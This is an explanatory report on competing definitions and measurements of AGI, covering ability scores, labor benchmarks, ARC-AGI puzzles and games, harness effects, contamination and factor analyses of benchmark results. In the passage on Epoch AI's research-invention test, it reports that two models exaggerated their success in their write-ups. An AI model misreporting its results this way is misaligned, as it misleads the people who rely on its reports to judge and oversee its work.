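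Bennett's comparison needs no weights, but it often gives no answer. If one robot can cook and clean and another can cook and drive, neither is more adaptable. Leike and Hutter's work suggests that this would always happen if the comparison included every environment a computer could simulate. They proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in all of these environments and better in some, because there are always environments that reward one agent's behaviour and punish the other's. So Bennett's comparison can only rank systems on a more limited set of tasks, which someone has to choose.

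Bennett defines AGI by a human standard, as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan and carry out useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. But human scientists can also learn to ride a bicycle or comfort a child. If those tasks count, a machine that made discoveries in every science might still not qualify. If they don't, someone has to decide which of a scientist's abilities matter.

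## How is AI compared with the range of human abilities?

Bennett's standard for AGI is a human scientist. Other definitions compare a machine with a well-educated adult, a sample of the population, or people doing paid work. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as a well-educated adult's. It measures ten equally weighted abilities based on CHC theory, psychologists' model that ranks human abilities from narrow to general. A system that passes every test scores 100% and counts as AGI. The paper scores two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

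| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has two points for deduction, four for finding rules, two for understanding what other people know, one for planning and one for adapting to feedback. One question testing understanding of what other people know describes a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy and asks whether the shopper carrying it to the till is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and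 understanding what other people know, half marks for finding rules, and none for adapting to feedback. Adapting to feedback here means working out an unstated sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong".

The test is a list of tasks with examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and people do the grading. This makes it harder for a company to train a model on the answers, but two graders could reach different totals.

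Hendrycks and colleagues add up scores for ten abilities drawn from CHC theory. They weight the abilities equally to reward breadth, and accept that other weights would be reasonable. The total measures breadth and isn't an estimate of g, because it doesn't come from correlations across people. GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points, not that it does better than 57% of adults.

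### What a zero does to an average

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to learn something new and remember it later. In one test, a model must recall a shopping list from an earlier conversation. Because the total score is a simple average of ten abilities, a zero on one lowers the total by only ten points, however much its absence would impair everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

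Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the average itself is wrong, because strength in one ability shouldn't make up for the absence of another. He replaces it with a family of averages:

average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here the s values are the scores and n is the number of abilities. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores matter more. At 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati calculates the average for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the mean of the results. On this measure, GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with 58% on the ordinary average (one point above the original figure), and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%.

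The lower figures depend on how zero scores are handled. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces it with a tiny positive number and gets a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. If he had used 1% as the lowest possible score, the result would have been about 39%. Without any replacement, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

He also points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale. Still, the geometric mean is more sensitive than the ordinary average to a very low score on one ability. If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30%, its ordinary average would rise by only three points, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%.

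How much GPT-5's zero on the memory test should count also depends on which tools the tester allows. *A Bad Definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the zero is unsurprising because the test disables external tools. Hendrycks and colleagues disable them because they regard them as workarounds that hide a weakness. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, by contrast, Brockman considers it a detail whether a system stores memories inside the model or in written notes, and thinks notes have worked surprisingly well.

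The LessWrong post's second objection is that some AGIs might not pass every test, even if others would. If that is right, a score of 100% would be good evidence that a system is AGI, but a lower score wouldn't show that it isn't. A person who can no longer form new memories would also lose points on this test, yet few people would say they lack general intelligence.

### Levels and percentiles

In 2023 a Google DeepMind group led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed comparing machines with the range of human performance instead of with a pass mark. Its scale has five levels, above a level zero for systems with no AI.

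| Level | Performance | Narrow example given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| Competent | At least as good as the median skilled adult | Siri |
| Expert | Better than 90% of skilled adults | Grammarly |
| Virtuoso | Better than 99% of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

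The second dimension is breadth. A narrow system does one task or a few related ones, while a general system does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Morris and colleagues placed the chatbots of 2023 at the emerging level of general AI and listed no systems at the higher general levels. "AGI" therefore covers everything from a system that does many tasks poorly to one that outperforms every human at all of them, so calling a system AGI is not very informative without giving its level.

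The 2023 levels didn't come with a set of tests. In 2026 Burnell and colleagues proposed a way to build one, based on ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation (producing speech, text or actions)
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking)
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

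A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. The resulting profile would give the percentage of people the system outperforms in each of ten faculties. A system below the median in any faculty would probably struggle with some real work. One above the median in all ten should do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

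The choice of comparison group greatly affects a system's rating. A program that plays chess better than 95% of all adults might still lose to most club players, so it could rank near the top of the 2026 scale but below "competent" on the 2023 scale.

Being above the median in every faculty is also a demanding standard, which most people don't meet. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, only about one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. A machine that fell below the median in one or two faculties would miss this standard, as would most people in the sample.

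The two lists of ten differ in ways that would change a system's result. Hendrycks and colleagues include speed in their list, while Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Leaving speed out would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 60% on the Hendrycks scale. Burnell and colleagues would also test a system together with its built-in tools, so a product that keeps notes could do well on memory.

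This plan has no results yet, since the paper profiles only imaginary systems. When Burnell and colleagues announced the plan, they named five faculties for which good tests were especially scarce: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. They offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests.

### Paid work

OpenAI's charter requires AGI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, whatever mental faculties it has. The standard would be easier to apply if the charter explained "most", which could mean more than half of all jobs, of all tasks or of all wages. A machine could reach one of these thresholds years before another.

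OpenAI and its investor Microsoft reportedly also considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues reject this definition because narrow technologies, such as the iPhone, can also generate large profits.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures something closer to the charter's definition. It gives AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, in fields such as design, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each agent's finished work with the professional's, and the agent's score is the percentage of projects on which they judge its work to be at least as good. When the index was introduced, the best agent scored 2.5%.

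Thirteen months later the AI company Anthropic released a new model with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives these scores on the index:

| Model | Projects done at least as well as by the professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
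| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

This is very fast progress, though 41.3% is still less than "most". The human standard is also demanding, because the agent has to match someone who does this kind of work for a living. The ordinary adult in DeepMind's sample would fail nearly all of these projects. But the index covers only work that a freelancer can deliver as files. Nursing, cooking, plumbing and managing a team are also economically valuable, and a high score would be little evidence that AI can do them.

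### Does a human test measure the same thing in a machine?

A machine given a human test will always get a score, but the score may not mean what it would for a person. *Position* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) compares this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where nobody would take a reading of zero to mean that the robot was dead.

They argue that researchers must first check for measurement invariance between people and machines, as they do between generations. In the usual model, a person's score on one question has three parts:

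score = starting level + loading × ability + chance

If people and machines have different starting levels or loadings, equal scores do not imply equal ability. For example, a person who has only heard a list of digits needs working memory to repeat it backwards, and people who do this well also tend to reason well. A language model receives the list as text and can refer back to it at every step, like a person reading the digits off a page, so its score may be very weak evidence of how well it reasons.

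Personality questionnaires provide the clearest evidence of a failure of invariance. They usually pair statements with opposites, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and reverse the scoring of the second. *GYROval* (2026) cites a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 language models and 29 questionnaires. In people, agreement with the statements correlated negatively with agreement with their opposites (−0.69 to −0.82). In the models the correlation was positive (0.61 to 0.81), so models that agreed with a statement tended to agree with its opposite too.

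A model like that can still have average scores similar to a human's. If it answers 4 out of 5 to both statements, reverse-scoring the second changes that 4 to a 2, and the mean is 3. Sühr and colleagues point out that human averages also lie near the middle of the scale, between 2.89 and 3.66 in one large sample. Researchers who compared only the averages might conclude that the model had a normal personality.

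Ability tests are less prone to this problem because they have right answers, and the evidence on them is more mixed. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews attempts to try out exam questions on language models instead of people. Questions that are hard for people are often hard for models too, but how closely the order of difficulty matches varies widely between subjects and tests. Ten models consistently underestimated the difficulty of the 1,031 questions from a Brazilian national exam.

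Burnell and colleagues avoid part of the objection by considering only what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it. A model that can translate a contract has that ability, even if it translates differently from a person. Problems arise when someone uses a model's score on one task to predict its performance on others. A person who gets full marks in mathematics can almost certainly remember a conversation from the day before. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but zero for storing new memories, so it is unsafe to assume that the patterns that let psychologists generalise from a few human tests also hold for machines.

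The Remote Labor Index is less vulnerable than the other two measures because it isn't meant to measure a mental ability. It still needs a representative sample of work, just as any average over many topics needs a representative sample of topics. Sühr and colleagues note that MMLU, a popular benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Law counts almost six times as much as chemistry in a simple average of the questions, though nobody has argued that legal knowledge is a better sign of general intelligence.

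### The claims that AGI has arrived

In February 2026 the journal *Nature* published a comment by four academics in philosophy, linguistics, AI and data science. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. Johnson, who wrote their university's account of the argument, explains that they define general intelligence by breadth, meaning ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and by depth, meaning strong performance in each. They then sort the evidence into three tiers:

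- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation. In one experiment, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.
- **Expert level:** gold medals in academic olympiads, solving problems at PhD level in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

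Chen and colleagues think that the best language models have reached the first two tiers, and that the third is too strict a requirement because few humans reach it. They also argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, a body or a human way of thinking. Everyone makes mistakes and misremembers things, and the physicist Stephen Hawking had general intelligence even though he could hardly move.

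These examples show that a mind can lack any one of these things and still be generally intelligent, but not that it could lack several at once. The comparison with individual people is still fair, and it exposes a weakness in stricter definitions, which require a machine to do well at everything when hardly any person does. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, criticizes Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "AGI". This matters because "general intelligence" is a loose description that fits nearly every adult, while AGI has several technical definitions that their argument doesn't address.

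OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In the Stratechery interview, he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and expected most people to place the threshold around the previous model, Astra or the next one. He came closest to defining it when he said that a real AI should be able to learn from its users and adapt to their needs.

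Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he credited Astra and mentioned the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train it. It was his second declaration of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived again, again* (2026). TechSpot suspects that he was trying to sell chips. He has a reason to, but the bigger problem is that nobody can check whether he is right without a definition of AGI.

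The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on AGI, responded a week after the launch with *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). The paper notes that neither man defined AGI or gave a test or threshold for it, and that no test is generally accepted. It therefore compares Astra's results with many of the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950.

Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. It also did well on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar environments, although its score depended heavily on the harness. It scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests business tasks.

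There was no direct evidence for several other tests. The Society could offer only results from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain. Its list also includes the coffee test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes this test as requiring a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage more recently proposed a set of ten very different tasks, with success at eight counting as strong evidence of generality.

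The Society also warns against crediting one system with what another has done. Within days of the launch, for example, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more powerful internal model had found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it.

### One system, five verdicts

Astra can be AGI or not, depending on the definition.

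| Standard | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: broad ability at expert level | Yes | They thought earlier models already qualified |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: 100% on ten abilities | Probably not | It has no published score, but the ban on outside memory would probably cost it points |
| DeepMind's 2023 levels | Yes, but probably only "emerging" | It matched the professional on 20.8% of freelance projects, where a median professional should manage about half |
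| Burnell and colleagues: above the median adult in all ten faculties | Unknown | Nobody has published a profile of it |
| OpenAI's charter: better than humans at most valuable work | No, judging by freelance projects | The same 20.8% |

On this evidence, Brockman's belief conflicts with his company's charter. Claude Fable 5.2 would be judged almost the same way, though at 41.3% it is much closer to "competent" and to the charter's "most".

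People disagree about which abilities count and about how good a system has to be at them. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google separates the two questions in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, where he tells Musser that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another AI researcher, tells Musser that today's systems still don't deserve the word "general", because a truly intelligent one would need to read far less and would learn much better from it. Meeting any of the five standards in the table wouldn't answer Bach's objection, since learning makes up only one-tenth of even DeepMind's profile.

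## How is an AI system's ability to learn unfamiliar tasks tested?

A test of learning has to use tasks that the learner hasn't already practised, and these are hard to find for a language model trained on much of the internet. François Chollet, who defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, has been working on such a test since 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs his ARC-AGI benchmarks (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus), which are now in their third version. AI systems have come close to the top score on all three versions.

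### Puzzles made of coloured squares

ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles on grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, in ten colours. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one of the public puzzles, the first grid is 3 by 3 and the second is 9 by 9. This invented pair follows the same rule:

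```
First grid     Second grid

■ ■ ·          ■ ■ ·   ■ ■ ·   · · ·
· · ■          · · ■   · · ■   · · ·
· · ·          · · ·   · · ·   · · ·

               · · ·   · · ·   ■ ■ ·
               · · ·   · · ·   · · ■
               · · ·   · · ·   · · ·

               · · ·   · · ·   · · ·
               · · ·   · · ·   · · ·
               · · ·   · · ·   · · ·
```

The large grid has nine blocks, one for each cell of the small grid. Wherever the small grid has a coloured cell, the matching block contains a copy of the whole small grid, and the other blocks are empty.

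The puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and symmetry, and each has its own rule, so knowing a lot of facts doesn't help. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve an average puzzle. They were much harder for computers. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, the best competition entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using a puzzle's examples just before the model answers. Around the same time, OpenAI's o1 and o3 made progress by working through a long series of intermediate steps before answering.

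ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but more complicated rules, and people need about five minutes per puzzle. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Commercial models, which don't have to run on the competition's limited hardware, soon did far better. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 90.4% for that model in July 2026.

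### Practising for the test

Some of this progress may come from practice rather than a better ability to learn. A developer can ask a model to invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them and check the answers with a program, then train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of rounds, the model will have practised something similar to almost any puzzle in the test. Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this if they are the same kind as the public ones.

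The Foundation believes that this has happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its main example is Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, and the Foundation gave the model grids of numbers without naming the benchmark or explaining what the numbers meant. In its reasoning, the model still correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is strong evidence that its training data included ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

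Other results suggest that systems can score well through narrow preparation. The winning team in 2025, from NVIDIA, used a small model and large numbers of generated puzzles. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that a model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2 with only 76 million adjustable values, too few to hold much general knowledge.

By Chollet's definition, so much practice should count against a system, but ARC-AGI scores take no account of it.

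### Games without instructions

The Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games that players have to explore for themselves, in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. An AI system's instructions begin "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and then explain only how to reply, not what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and colours don't have their conventional meanings, such as green for "go". Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

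In every game, the first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. It has nine levels, and players have to discover the rules by experimenting. When GPT-6 Astra played it with programming tools, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go.

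The designers tried to make each game unlike the others. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also checked that pressing keys at random would almost never complete a level, except in some tutorials.

Only 25 of the games are public. The Foundation uses 55 others to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition. These private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

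### Counting actions

An AI system's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it takes. The paper gives this formula for a single level:

level score = min(1.15, h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the AI took. The "min" caps the ratio at 1.15, however few actions the AI takes. Suppose the human baseline is 30 actions.

| AI's actions | h / a | Level score |
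|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5, which counts as 1.15 | 132% |
| 30 | 1 | 100% |
| 40 | 0.75 | 56% |
| 60 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 150 | 0.2 | 4% |

Squaring the ratio penalises systems that complete a level by trying everything. The table stops at 150 because the Foundation ends an official run when the AI has taken five times as many actions as the baseline. Unlike the paper, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limits the level score itself to 115%, which would change only the first row.

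Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level has a weight of 1, the second a weight of 2, and so on, for a total of 15. If an AI takes 40 actions on each of the first four levels, where the baseline is 30, it scores 56% on each of them. If it then fails the fifth, its score for the game is 56% × 10/15, or about 38%. Even perfect play on the first four levels would earn only 67%. The final score is the average over all games, so a system that scores 60% has not necessarily won 60% of them.

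Only actions in the game count toward the score, and the AI can reason for any length of time between moves. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game the system needed, but not how much computation it used or how much it had learned beforehand.

### What counts as human performance

To set the baseline, the Foundation paid nearly 500 members of the public to play the games at a testing centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, none of whom had seen it before. Each person had 90 minutes to play as many games as they could, with a $5 bonus for each one they finished. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If an even number of people completed the level, the baseline is the higher of the two middle values. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two people finished it.

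The Foundation often says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts (42%).

Leaving out the people who failed makes the baseline harder to match, especially on later levels. In a game called sp80, only two of the 12 players completed all six levels, so the baseline for the last level is the number of actions taken by the slower of those two. An AI that scores 100% on sp80 has done far better than the typical player, since seven of the 12 completed two levels or fewer. The six levels' weights add up to 21, so those seven could score at most (1 + 2) / 21, or 14%.

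However, some people who stopped could probably have finished. Half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes, and the bonus gave people a reason to abandon a hard game for an easier one. The researchers excluded people who did this flagrantly, but milder cases would still lower the completion rate.

Low completion rates also raised doubts about ARC-AGI-2. *arc agi 2 human baseline surpassed updated*, a post on LessWrong, questions the use of puzzles that only two out of nine people solved, partly because some puzzles may have more than one valid answer. The designers knew that some were ambiguous, so they allowed two guesses. Ambiguity is less of a problem in the games, because a player who misunderstands the goal can keep trying until the level ends.

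### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write and lost the rest of its reasoning after each move. It developed a shorthand for these notes, writing plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for moving parts of a puzzle in the right order. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each company has built for its own models. OpenAI's preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the earlier part of a long session.

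The higher figure comes closer to measuring whether the model can learn a new game, because people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The lower figure also depends on how well the model chooses what to write down, which is a useful skill. The Foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to win under those conditions, but a person who did badly because they couldn't remember their recent thoughts wouldn't necessarily be a slow learner.

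Later models show the same gap. The figures below come from ARC Prize and Faisal.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

The harness can affect a model's score more than its reasoning effort does. With reasoning effort set to "none", the first Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the Standard harness. The technology site TNW makes this comparison in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. It also points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness.

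TNW's headline goes too far, though. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the same kind of memory had tripled Sol's score. Sol's standard score on the public games, which are easier, was 13.3%, and tripling that gives only 40%. Most of the difference between 40% and 99.9% must come from the model.

The memory features in the Provider Adapter are also general-purpose, unlike a harness built for particular games. The Foundation tested one such harness, from Duke University, with Claude Opus 4.6. It raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but on bp35 the score was 0% with or without it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions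 and use it to plan. Their 99% is less impressive than Astra's because it comes from the public games and because they replayed low-scoring games with a stronger model and kept the better result, while the human players had only one attempt.

A well-designed harness can still help a model do well on games that nobody has prepared for. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition entry that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3 using an openly available model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agent did not train on the test games. It kept files of the rules it had confirmed, the guesses it had ruled out and the programs it could reuse. Since Frieder designed this system for the benchmark, its score partly reflects his design work.

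Astra also learned the games from less experience than people needed. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised the Foundation, which had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even after they could finish the games. However, the 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, whereas the Foundation paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus bonuses.

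A high score on the older puzzles is a poor guide to how a model will do on the games. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed a smaller model, Inkling 2 Small, with 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Practice on similar puzzles could explain the gap, as could the harness or the fact that the games also require exploration and a good memory.

### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

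The Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn a game that ordinary people pick up in ten minutes doesn't have that ability, so the March 2026 scores were good evidence that AGI did not yet exist. But learning all the games shows only that a system can learn short puzzle games. When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that reaching the highest possible score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra reached that score.

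One reason is that the games are much simpler than most of what people learn. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every level has a definite end. A new manager, by contrast, has to deal with colleagues who change their behaviour in response to the manager's decisions, and may never find out whether a decision was right.

Another possible problem is that a developer could generate thousands of games similar to the secret test games and train a model on them, as with the grid puzzles. OpenAI was studying its models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 in July, before it released Astra. That isn't evidence that it trained Astra on similar games, but it shows why a score on a well-known benchmark becomes harder to interpret over time.

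The games also have solutions that their designers already know. Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI systems can come up with new ideas. The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a method of training AI and compared what they produced with a method that human researchers had recently developed. Two of the models had not seen the human method.

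Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the improvement that the human method had produced, and Claude Fable 5 achieved only 2%. If the human method had raised a score from 50 to 70, for example, Sol's would have raised it to 53 and Fable's to 50.4. Both models also exaggerated their success in their write-ups.

This one task doesn't show that AI can't invent anything. Faisal notes that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude have since proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The Foundation thinks current AI can work through open problems exhaustively once someone has stated them formally. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, whereas testing an idea about training takes an expensive experiment whose result may be hard to interpret.

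Epoch AI also tested two newer models, which did better but didn't fully match the human method. Both models already knew about that method from their training, so their results can't show how well they would have done at inventing it. A test of invention is therefore even harder to reuse than a test of learning, because it can't measure invention in a model that has already read the answer.

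## Do AI benchmark scores reveal one general ability?

Language models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Psychologists proposed g after finding the same pattern in people, so several researchers have applied factor analysis to benchmark scores, treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a mental test. Most of these researchers find one large factor. But newer and larger models tend to be better at everything, which would produce a large factor even if no single ability explained the scores.

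### Factor analyses of language models

In an early study from 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. According to Krakauer, Ilić and Gignac described this factor as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled crystallised ability and they saw little sign of fluid ability.

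Two studies from 2026 found a factor that explained even more of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. Human mental tests vary much more in their g loadings.

Krakauer used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Nineteen models had scores on all five. A single component, meaning a weighted total of the five scores chosen to capture as much of their variance as possible, accounted for 90% of the variance.

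These percentages are hard to compare because a general factor accounts for a larger share of the variance when the tests are similar and when the sample ranges from very weak to very strong models.

Krakauer also divided 22 models by release date and repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks.

| Release date | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
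| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He thinks that the general factor was strongest while every company took the same approach of training larger models on more data, and that it weakened as companies began to specialise. The last row provides almost no evidence for this, because with only four models, three components can account for all the variance, and the first would get at least a third of it even if the scores were random. Krakauer accepts that the last period has too few models for a statistical test. The fall from 92% to 80% is slightly stronger evidence, but it still depends on only 15 models. It could also come from the benchmarks becoming too easy. As the best models approach the maximum score, their scores differ less and correlations shrink, for the same reason that they shrink among employees hired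 for their high test scores.

Krakauer then removed the general component and correlated what was left. The average correlation among the five benchmarks was −0.24, which he reads as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. This reading is probably mistaken, because removing the general component is close to subtracting each model's own average, so a model that is above its average on one benchmark has to be below it on others. With five benchmarks, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The pairs that remained positive are more informative: competition mathematics still correlated with graduate science (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53). Related skills therefore seem to cluster in models, as they do in people.

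### Newer and larger models are better at everything

Suppose that scores on a law benchmark and a coding benchmark correlate 0.9 across models, and that each also correlates 0.9 with release date. A standard formula gives the correlation that remains after allowing for date:

remaining correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁d × r₂d) / √((1 − r₁d²)(1 − r₂d²))

Here r₁₂ is the correlation between the benchmarks, and r₁d and r₂d are their correlations with release date. The result is (0.9 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. Law scores account for 81% of the variance in coding scores across all the models, but would account for only 22% among models released at the same time.

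Epoch AI compared pairs of benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates raises these figures, because a model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test. Mixing small children with adults in a study of strength would raise the correlations between strength tests in the same way.

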